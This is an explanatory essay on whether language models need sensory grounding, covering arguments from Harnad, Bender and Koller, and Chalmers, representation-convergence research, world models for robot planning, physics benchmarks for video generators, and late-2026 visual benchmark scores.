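Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. The argument behind the example runs roughly as follows:

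1. A purely symbolic system has access only to symbols and to rules for combining them by their shape.
2. Relations among symbols do not determine what any of the symbols stands for.
3. The symbols in a person's thoughts do stand for things, without anyone else having to interpret them.
4. A purely symbolic system is therefore not an adequate model of the mind. Something other than symbols must connect some of its symbols to the world.

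Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules, but he adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Learning from a whole literature is close to how language models train.

His solution is a modest amount of perception. A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight, and to name them, can learn the word "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees. Only a basic vocabulary needs direct grounding, because other words can be grounded through descriptions that use it.

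Harnad also limits the problem to models of the mind. If a symbolic system does everything its developers want, he sees no reason to demand that its symbols have meanings of their own. He still thinks grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aim a related argument at language models:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which concerns things outside language.
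2. A model trained only to predict text receives the expressions without the intentions.
3. The expressions alone do not contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send vague praise, because it has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with actual objects. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

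The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about performance, and the prediction has not held up well. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out. Bender and Koller had argued that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, which underestimates how well a network can generalise from patterns in text. Their claim about meaning may still be true, but it matters less to a lab if the lack of meaning does not show in the model's answers.

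The claim also covers only models trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that other signals, such as tests that record what a program should output for a given input, can supply part of the missing connection. Today's chatbots receive many such signals during reinforcement learning, so the argument would only partly apply even to a chatbot that had never processed an image.

### Can something think without senses?

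Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces one version of the grounding argument to the premises that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. He argues mainly against the second premise.

Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images but can do arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. This does not seem contradictory, so Chalmers treats it as possible unless someone finds a reason why it is not. He considers several possible reasons, including the theories that concepts consist partly of sensory experience and that thought depends on the body. In each case he finds good support for the claim that some thoughts depend on sensory experience or the body, but little for the claim that all do. For example, the concept "red" may well include something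 sensory, but "two" probably does not.

The argument depends on inferring what is possible from what people can imagine, and Chalmers admits that it is not conclusive. It also shows only that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

Chalmers thinks that a being without senses could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not space as people experience it. Language would fill some of the other gaps. Someone who reads enough sentences about Barack Obama can think about him without having met him, and he sees no obvious reason why a being that receives only text could not do the same.

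Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a network's internal states be about anything. They separate five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog does not provide this, because the picture is another representation, and something still has to make it a picture of a dog. They set two conditions:

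- The state must carry information about the thing, though the route can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their knowledge goes back to people who have. Text carries information about the world in the same way.
- Learning or selection must have given the state the job of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such job, so it cannot be mistaken. A representation can be.

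Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their case for referential grounding mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. They conclude that a text-only chatbot can have referential grounding, while CLIP, which was trained only to match images with captions, lacks it. On this account, adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

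Coelho Mollo and Millière make a better case that perception is not necessary for grounding than that it is not sufficient. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they require only that a state was selected because the information it carries helped the system succeed. A state in CLIP that detects dogs seems to meet this requirement, since it survives training because it helps match photographs of dogs with captions about dogs. Human feedback is also less closely tied to the facts than they suggest, since raters reward what they believe, and some of their beliefs are false. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

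### What text-only models know about colour, space and sound

Experiments can test whether a model trained only on text has learned how the things it describes are related, though they cannot settle what a word refers to. For example, orange looks more like red than like green, and Lyon is closer to Paris than to Tokyo. Researchers give the model the words for such things and record the vectors it produces. They may then train a probe, a simple formula that predicts something physical from the vector, such as a city's latitude. They test the probe on words that were not used to train it. However, with few words and thousands of numbers in each vector, a probe can fit almost anything. Researchers can instead compare the distances between the vectors with the distances between the things.

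In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared the distances between colour words in RoBERTa, a text-only model, with how similar the colours look to people. They used data from 51 people who had each named 330 colour samples, and kept 20 common colour words. They put each word into three plain sentences, such as "The color red", and recorded 4,096 numbers for it from RoBERTa. They then placed the words in a three-dimensional space that preserved the distances as closely as possible, and rotated and scaled the result to compare it with CIELAB, a standard map of perceived colour similarity.

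The two layouts were roughly the same. A third layout, computed from 300,000 pixel colours sampled from small photographs, also resembled them. In that one, colours counted as similar if they often occurred within four pixels of each other. The paper shows the match in pictures, without a score, and uses only 20 words. But the result agrees with earlier work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that larger language models matched human colour perception more closely.

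Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment on spatial concepts by Patel and Pavlick, who drew small grids out of text characters and taught GPT-3 a few direction words by example. GPT-3 could then use related direction words that weren't in the examples, even when the grid was rotated. Memorised text can't easily explain this, because the rotated grids gave the words unusual meanings. Huh and colleagues cite a study of sound by Ngo and Kim, who found that the vectors of language models roughly match those of audio models after a linear transformation, a simple combination of stretching and rotating.

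Text-only models can also use visual knowledge. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which Sharma and colleagues had language models write code that draws pictures, then trained a vision network only on those pictures. The network learned to represent images reasonably well.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), by Han and colleagues, examines where such knowledge comes from. The researchers trained language models on different mixtures of text, then added vision and measured how well each model handled images. They found two largely separate abilities. Reasoning about images came mostly from text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving with more of that text. Perception came from a broad range of text and depended more than reasoning did on the image encoder and later visual training. Text describing the visual world was important, but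 the benefit of adding more soon levelled off.

This helps explain why text improves vision more than vision improves text. It also suggests that a language model can learn how to reason about a scene from text alone, but needs visual training to recognize what is in the scene.

### Do all models converge on the same picture of the world?

Huh and colleagues go further and propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on the wall, and they compare images and text to different shadows of the same things.

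To test this, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair $i$, they found the $k=10$ images closest to the image, $S(\phi_i)$, and the ten captions closest to the caption, $S(\psi_i)$, and calculated how many pairs appeared in both lists:

$$m_i=\frac{1}{k}\left|S(\phi_i)\cap S(\psi_i)\right|.$$

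A photograph of a lighthouse and its caption score 0.3 if three of the ten images nearest to the photograph have captions among the ten nearest to its caption. The alignment between two models is the average score over all image-caption pairs.

Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is far above the roughly 0.01 (10/1,023) expected from two unrelated sets of neighbours, though it means the models share on average fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Part of it comes from what captions leave out, because more detailed captions gave higher scores.

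The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect convergence. The pointwise mutual information of two events compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose two colours each make up 10% of pixels. By chance they would be neighbours 1% of the time, so if they are neighbours 3% of the time, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 3, or about 1.1. Huh and colleagues prove that in an idealised world, certain networks learn vectors whose similarity equals the PMI plus a constant, whatever kind of data they train on. The proof assumes that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, which real captions and photographs don't do. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a description cannot fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that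 a belief in free speech is hard to convey in a photograph.

The evidence also depends on the choice of measure. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between all items, showed only a very weak trend in the team's early tests. The team defends the neighbour measure by arguing that a model need not know exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it narrows the finding to partial agreement between models about which things are close together, rather than about all the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models is limited to the neighbour measure.

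The main re-test is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), it suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from the growing number of chance correlations in larger models. The original method is open to this problem because Huh and colleagues compared many pairs of layers and kept the highest score, which gives deeper networks more opportunities to score high by chance. This is unlikely to explain a score sixteen times the chance level, but it may have exaggerated how much alignment grows with model size.

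Other critics accept that the representations are similar but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge on the distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that matching statistics cannot determine what a state represents. For example, a state that responds to dogs and to some foxes might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or fox" and always be right.

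The hypothesis does conflict with Bender and Koller on a testable point. They imagine a model trained on English text and a large, unconnected set of photographs, and argue that it could not answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Huh and colleagues expect that two sufficiently similar representations could be matched without paired examples. So far the practical evidence favours Bender and Koller, since the network that Tong and colleagues trained needed captioned images to learn to answer such questions, which is not surprising given an alignment of 0.16.

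### The case for acting in the world

Supporters of embodiment think perception is not enough either. In the essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that general intelligence must include solving physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that joining modalities cannot replace acting in the world. He would start with a system that interacts with its environment and let its ability to handle images and language develop from that interaction.

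The best reason to agree is that acting helps a learner tell causes from correlations. Umbrellas and wet streets often appear together in footage, but anyone who opens an umbrella on a dry day learns that umbrellas do not make streets wet. A learner that can act can also choose the test that would resolve its uncertainty, while one that only watches must rely on that test appearing in its footage.

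Research on children offers some support for the view that understanding requires perception. Bender and Koller cite findings that Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German, and that babies learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person but not from recordings. However, these results concern social contact more than physical action, and language models do learn languages from text, though they use far more of it than any child receives.

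Harnad came to describe grounding in terms of action as well as perception. *Language Writ Large* (2024), his dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes the usual Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, from a harder version in which it must also match a person's abilities in the physical world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière challenge this view with a thought experiment in which brain implants record everything millions of people sense and do throughout their lives, and a network is trained to predict those recordings. The network would never act during training, but its data would contain the results of those people's actions. A supporter of embodiment has to explain what the network would still lack. It could not choose its own experiments, but that might only slow its learning.

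A body does not guarantee grounding either. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke instructions into steps for the robot to carry out, but the model was not trained on whether the steps worked, so it learned nothing from the robot's experience. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider newer robot models more interesting because their training connects perception and action with success.

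Tong and colleagues agree with Spiegel that text is inadequate, but their remedy is to train on images and video as well. They call text "a lossy compression of reality" that leaves out much of the physics and geometry of the world. They also use Plato's cave, comparing text to the shadows and visual data to the world outside. Huh and colleagues count photographs among the shadows, which is more accurate because even video is a lossy compression that omits weight, temperature and force.

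Whether a model needs perception to understand something depends on whether it can recover the missing information elsewhere. A large body of text evidently preserves much of how colours relate to one another, even though no single sentence describes all of those relations. Text is a less promising source for how hard to grip an egg, because few people have had a reason to write that down.

### Necessary, or only cheaper?

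Chalmers gives good reasons to think that mathematical understanding does not require perception, though a full grasp of "red" might. But a lab cannot decide how to use its computing power on this basis alone, because perception could make learning more efficient even where understanding does not require it.

Huh and colleagues suggest that if different kinds of data lead to the same representation, the main advantage of combining them may be that a model needs fewer examples. They compare this with William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind could, on gaining sight, tell shapes apart by looking. Their hypothesis predicts that the person would fail at first but learn quickly, and they cite a study that found this pattern in children who were born blind and later gained sight. Han and colleagues similarly found that language models that already have some visual knowledge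 need relatively little visual training to use it.

Chalmers expects a multimodal model to have no advantage on text tasks over a capable text-only model that receives the same information in words. He points to the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4, which got equal or very similar scores on most standardised tests. Huh and colleagues, however, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 results as evidence that training on images improves performance on text. Chalmers' reading fits the controlled experiments better, including the one in which Wu and colleagues replaced images with padding.

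In practice, text rarely carries the same information as an image, because nobody writes down everything in a photograph. Liew and colleagues estimate that, for predicting captions, it would take about 77 tokens of plain text to replace one token of captioned images. Perception may therefore be by far the most efficient way for a model to learn what it needs to know about the visual world, even if it could learn much of this without perception. There is no comparable evidence that images make it more efficient to learn to prove theorems or write code.

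## Predicting video, simulating worlds and controlling robots

Supporters of video training expect that a network trained to predict footage will also learn how the world works. Robotics is a demanding test of this, because a robot has to predict the results of different movements before choosing one.

### Planning with a world model

A world model is a function that takes the current state of a scene and an action, and returns the next state:

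$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).$$

The state can be a camera image or the vectors an encoder makes from it. An ordinary video generator has no separate input for the action. Given a picture of a cup near the edge of a table, it produces one likely continuation. A world model has to produce different continuations for a push to the left and a push to the right.

A planner uses this function to try out actions without performing them. It applies $f$ repeatedly to a proposed sequence of $H$ actions and looks for the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal:

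$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}} d(\hat{s}_H,\,s_{\text{goal}}).$$

There are far too many sequences to try them all, so many planners use the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a set of action sequences at random.
2. Use the world model to predict where each one leads.
3. Score each sequence by the distance between its predicted end state and the goal.
4. Keep the best few, then either act on their average or draw new sequences close to them and repeat.

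Errors build up over a long plan because each prediction starts from the one before. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the robot performs only the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

### The navigation experiment

Tong and colleagues tested whether their jointly trained network could work as a world model for a moving robot. Each training example contained four frames from the robot's camera, a movement, and the frame the camera recorded afterwards. The data came from an earlier system, the Navigation World Model, which feeds movements into its network as special vectors. Tong and colleagues instead wrote each movement as ordinary text, with three numbers for forward motion, sideways motion and turning. For example, a step forward is "+0.5, 0, 0" and a left turn is "+0.2, 0, +0.5". The network could already generate images from text, so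 it needed no new parts.

In the test, the network received recent camera frames and a picture of the goal. The planner sampled 120 two-second sequences of eight movements, and the network predicted a frame after every movement. The planner then compared the last frame of each sequence with the goal picture and averaged the five best sequences. One round requires 960 predicted frames, or 24,000 denoising steps at the study's usual 25 per frame. The researchers measured how far the plan departed from the recorded route, but did not run it on a robot.

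They first compared different kinds of extra training data. The baseline network trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data, and adding another 50 billion reduced its errors moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video instead reduced errors the most, and text and captioned images also helped. Recordings of robot navigation are scarce, so the navigation-only networks may have trained on the same routes many times.

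In another set of runs, the researchers fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance levelled off at about 1%, or two billion tokens. They conclude that the network learns to predict the results of movement mostly from general training.

The general data also contained actions, which qualifies that conclusion. When the researchers reduced the navigation data, they replaced part of it with video clips that have written descriptions of the action between one moment and the next. A network with 1% navigation data therefore still trained on many examples of what an action does. The experiment shows that a network needs few examples from a particular robot, but not that it can learn to plan from video without any action data. Driving around is also an easy case, since it mostly changes the camera's viewpoint and rarely moves anything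 else.

The network could also follow some plain-language commands. In one demonstration it responded to "get out of the shadow!", although its navigation data expressed movements only as numbers.

### Solving problems by generating a video

A large video generator can sometimes solve a problem by showing the solution. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, and checked whether the resulting eight-second video completed the task. They tried 62 tasks with twelve videos each and judged the results themselves:

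| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred picture | 100% |
| Open a jar with two robot hands | 100% |
| Fetch a walnut from an aquarium with a tool | 92% |
| Pack the objects that fit into a backpack | 75% |
| Complete a small Sudoku | 67% |
| Drive a robot to a blue area | 58% |
| Show objects falling on Earth | 50% |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 50% |
| Show how to roll a burrito | 25% |
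| Lead a mouse through a maze to its cheese | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Rotate two metal balls in one hand | 8% |

The researchers treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. This is a generous standard, since a rate of 8% means that about one video in twelve succeeds. The video model may not be responsible for every success, either. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku.

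They also ran larger tests on seven tasks. Veo 3 found a valid path through 78% of mazes of five by five cells within ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about three months earlier. A robot would need some way to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy for a maze but hard for most household jobs. Allowing ten attempts can also make weak performance look strong. When the researchers asked Veo 3 to line up between one and nine animals, it produced the right number within ten attempts up to 93% of the time, but ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time.

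The maze results offer some support for Hassabis's idea of planning in pictures. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written as text but worse on nine-by-nine mazes, and it generally struggled with mazes given as images. Wiedemer and colleagues compare generating a solution frame by frame to a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Veo 3 was much weaker at visual analogies. It could copy a change of colour or size from one object to another, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing.

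The prompt's wording also made a large difference. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, the first-attempt success rate differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. The researchers reasonably conclude that their scores understate what the model can do. But a robot that plans with such a model would need it to work without a tuned prompt.

### Whether generated videos obey physics

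A falling ball can look convincing in a video even if it accelerates at the wrong rate. Measuring the error is difficult because a generated video has no reliable scale. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by comparing two objects in the same scene. Two blocks of different mass, for example, should slide down identical ramps in the same time. For two quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ that should be equal, the score is

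$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}.$$

Blocks that arrive after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds would score 0.8. For projectiles and collisions, the researchers count only how often the correct object travels farther.

All six generators they tested scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, but none exceeded 0.42 on physics. The three best were:

| Test | Veo 3.1 | Gemini Omni | Wan2.2-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
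| Bouncing | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Falling | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Sliding with friction | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Rolling | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Projectiles | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Collisions | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Springs | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Pendulums | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google promises a better intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids. The first version of Omni did much better than Veo 3.1 on sliding and pendulums but worse on falling and bouncing, so the overall gain was small. Its clearer advantage is in editing, where a user can change a clip over several turns of conversation, including what happens in the scene. Changing what happens is a little like giving a world model a different action. But a tool for film-makers has to break the laws of physics on request, as in Google's example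 of a mirror that ripples like liquid when touched.

The larger models that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested scored higher on average, although they also say that making a network larger does not improve its physics. The larger Cosmos-2.5 model scored 0.20 against 0.15 for the smaller one, and the larger Wan2.2 model scored 0.42 against 0.21. The gains were uneven, and each larger model did worse than its smaller counterpart on at least one physical law.

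A planner chooses between actions by comparing their predicted results, so it needs more than plausible motion. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated motion changes when the stated conditions change. It measured the gravity in each video by finding the setting that made a physics simulator best reproduce the motion. When the model MiniMax-H3 was asked for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, the objects fell as if it were 11.8, which is stronger than the Earth's 9.8. Across ten models, the correlation between the requested and the measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for physically correct videos.

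They also tested pairs of conditions that should have opposite outcomes. In one pair, a fast-moving book knocks a can onto a shelf, while a slower book leaves the can on the table. The best model got both outcomes right in only 42% of the pairs that the automatic evaluator could judge, even though the prompts described what should happen.

*PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem within single videos. When two objects should have behaved differently, such as pendulums of different lengths, two leading models made their behaviour too similar in about three-quarters of videos. The typical video showed at most a third of the difference that the physical law predicts. A planner could not rely on such a model to distinguish a gentle push from a hard one, however realistic both videos looked. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers likewise call a video useful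 to an agent only if its changes can be traced to states, actions and contacts.

Video prediction may still be able to teach physics despite these failures. Few videos on the internet state the strength of gravity, so a generator might accurately show how things fall on the Moon without linking that motion to the figure "1.62". When Li and colleagues trained a model further on simulated videos with known settings, its errors fell, even for kinds of interaction missing from that training. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the training data.

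Performance also depends heavily on the phenomenon. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 40 simulated experiments, and the best scored 58 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 for showing water settle at the same level in connected vessels, but they averaged 27 for a ball in free fall. None earned any physics points for showing a floating block of ice with a stone inside melting, which should lower the water level. Gao and colleagues suggest that stable arrangements are easier to get right than motion or a chain of events.

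### Predicting something simpler than pixels

Yann LeCun thinks predicting pixels is the wrong goal, because a network uses much of its capacity on unpredictable, irrelevant details. If a robot drives past a tree on a windy day, every leaf affects the pixel error, although the robot only has to detect the tree. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the next image instead of the image itself.

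*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a simple version. An encoder $E$ turns the current observation $o_k$ into a vector. A predictor $P$ takes that vector and the action $a_k$, which a small network $g$ has put into a suitable format, and predicts the vector of the next observation. Training minimises

$$\lVert P(E(o_k),g(a_k))-E(o_{k+1})\rVert^2+\lambda R(E).$$

The model does not have to redraw the scene, so the encoder can leave out the leaves. But the encoder could also give every image the same vector, which would make predictions perfectly accurate but useless. The term $R$ penalises this failure, known as collapse, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Planning works as before, except that the planner compares predicted vectors with the vector of the goal picture and does not have to generate images.

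The best-known test on real robots is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The researchers first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that takes actions into account. With no further training, robot arms in two laboratories could use it to pick up objects and place them as shown in a goal picture. Like the navigation experiment, this result suggests that a model can learn most of what it needs from general video and then adapt to a robot with little data. The evidence is stronger here because the initial training used no action labels and real robots carried out the plans.

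Later projects extend the method. *RoboJEPA* keeps the V-JEPA encoder fixed and trains larger predictors on data from several kinds of robot. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that with V-JEPA 2, the robot has to wait while the system searches through possible actions. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, so it can act immediately or compare several proposals first.

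LeCun's argument is persuasive about leaves, but which details are irrelevant depends on the task. In some Atari games, for example, the ball is only a few pixels wide. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that DIAMOND, a model that generates full images, did better on Atari games than earlier models that compressed each image into discrete tokens, because it preserved details that mattered. Generated video is also much easier to check than a predicted vector because, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out, people can watch it and notice mistakes.

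The two camps are also closer than the debate suggests. LeCun co-wrote the March study, in which the network predicts SigLIP 2's semantic codes and a separate decoder turns them into pixels. His objection is about what a model should predict, and he agrees with Google DeepMind that it should learn from video.

### How a vision-language model controls a robot

A robot can also work without an explicit world model. Developers can take a model that already handles images and text and train it to output movements, producing a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's RT-2 did this in 2023 by representing movements as ordinary tokens.

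Seven numbers can describe a small movement of a robot arm: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Developers divide the range of each number into 256 steps and give each step a token. If the hand can move up to five centimetres either way along an axis, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. An operator performs a task many times by remote control. Each moment of a demonstration becomes a training example, with the camera image and the instruction as input and seven action tokens as the correct output. The model learns by next-token prediction, just as it learned language. When the robot is working, a program turns the tokens back into motor commands, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

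The model keeps much of what it learned from the web, so it can follow instructions about objects that never appeared in the demonstrations. Predicting one token at a time is slow, so many newer controllers use flow matching to generate a short stretch of continuous movement at once.

Demonstrations are expensive, so developers also want to use video, including clips generated by a video model. But video shows what happened without recording the motor commands. According to *Physical AI* (2026), developers can estimate the missing actions in generated clips, replay them in a physics simulator and keep only the actions whose simulated motion matches the clip. Google DeepMind's Genie, a model that generates playable game worlds, inferred its own set of actions from unlabelled internet videos.

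Many humanoid robots use two models, a reasoning model that makes the plan and a vision-language-action model that turns each step into low-level commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). The Gemini Robotics 2 models, released in July, can control a humanoid's whole body. According to Google DeepMind (2026), one version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of data.

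### How often robots succeed

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That is a strong result for a real factory, although the job is narrow and repetitive. Longer jobs need greater reliability, because a robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time and could not recover from mistakes would finish a 20-step job only 44% of the time.

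The same month, Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. The two results are not directly comparable, since one comes from a real robot doing a single job and the other from a simulation with varied tasks. But Astra accepts only text and still images, so a model can do fairly well at controlling a robot without taking in video. This gives some support to labs that put text and code first.

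Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. They cannot yet control a humanoid without a pretrained controller. A text-first lab could therefore supply the planning, but someone would still have to train the controller on physical data.

Speed is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, warns of long delays between commands because language models take time to run and have to communicate over the internet. Such delays are acceptable when a robot is choosing which box to pack next, but not when it is falling and has to react immediately.

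### Touch and force

A camera shows where a robot's fingers are, but not how hard they are pressing. A loose grip on a glass and a dangerously tight one can look the same until the glass slips or breaks. More internet video will not solve this, because ordinary footage contains no measurements of force.

Still, robots have done more without touch than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone by training on more demonstrations. Force has visible effects in these tasks, since a jammed key stops moving and peanut butter spreads under the knife. Vision is likely to help less when the first visible sign of too much force is damage.

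Robots still struggle with fine manual work. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's own figures show that robots running Gemini Robotics 2 were slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Several research groups are now adding touch sensing to world models. *ContactWorld* (2026), for example, studies how best to represent vision and touch together. Someone has to record the touch data with robots or sensor-equipped gloves, whereas developers of video models can download the data they need.

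## How well current models see and reason about what they see

The best models of late 2026 score about as high as the best human experts on exam questions about diagrams, scans and charts. They are less reliable at simple perception, such as counting objects. A model can also score high on a visual test without using the images.

### Scores in late 2026

The best-known test is MMMU-Pro, which has about 1,700 university-level multiple-choice questions that combine text with pictures. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%, according to Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90.6% in a separate run, according to Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the original MMMU, an easier set of questions. GPT-4o scored about 64% in 2024.

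Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because their scores are too close to tell apart. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 87.5% in November 2025, and the measurement error is about one point.

Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Most of these scores come from comparison tables that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 4 models:

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
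| Chartography (reading charts) | GPT-6.2 Sol, 75.1% | Gemini 4 Neon, 73.5% | Claude Fable 5.2, 73.4% |
| LVBench (long videos) | GPT-6.2 Sol, 87.6% | Gemini 4 Neon, 89.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, 83.7% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 (spatial reasoning) | GPT-6 Astra, 49.7% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 58.6% | Claude Opus 5.5, 51.2% |
| MKA (work with dense visual files) | GPT-6.2 Sol, 52.7% | Gemini 4 Neon, 56.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 53.0% |

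Google created the last of these tests and launched it in November (Doshi and Caine, 2026, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*). An agent has to read files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and produce what a professional would make from them. The leading models manage only a little over half of this work, despite near-perfect exam results. Neither Google nor Anthropic gives human scores for the tests in the table.

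Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is the source of Fable 5.2's chart score and gives the previous version, Fable 5.1, only 44.8%. Visual skills can improve that much between versions, so results even a few months old may be out of date. There is no similar three-way comparison for sound, because the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models do not accept audio.

### What has been fixed since 2024, and what has not

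In 2024, models were known to misread charts. On the reasoning questions of CharXiv, a test built from charts in scientific papers, GPT-4o scored 47.1% that year, while people scored 80.5%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.4% in November 2025, according to a table of launch results that Kellogg (2025) transcribed in *Bluesky Thread*. In the same table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests the screen understanding that agents need to click on the right thing.

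Models can now transcribe text from images well too. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro vs GPT-6 Astra*, by the computer vision company Roboflow, Astra averages 83.4% over five practical tasks, against 57.6% for the older Gemini. Roboflow found in September 2026 that Astra, at low reasoning effort, scored 95.9% on transcription but only 60.9% on reading out a single value. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since one wrong digit makes a single value wrong but barely lowers the score for a page of text. The lower score still matters for tasks such as reading an electricity meter from a photo, where the user needs a single value.

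Current models still have trouble counting objects. In August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 74.3% on this task and Claude Fable 5 scored 63.5%, according to Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 vs Muse Spark 1.2*.

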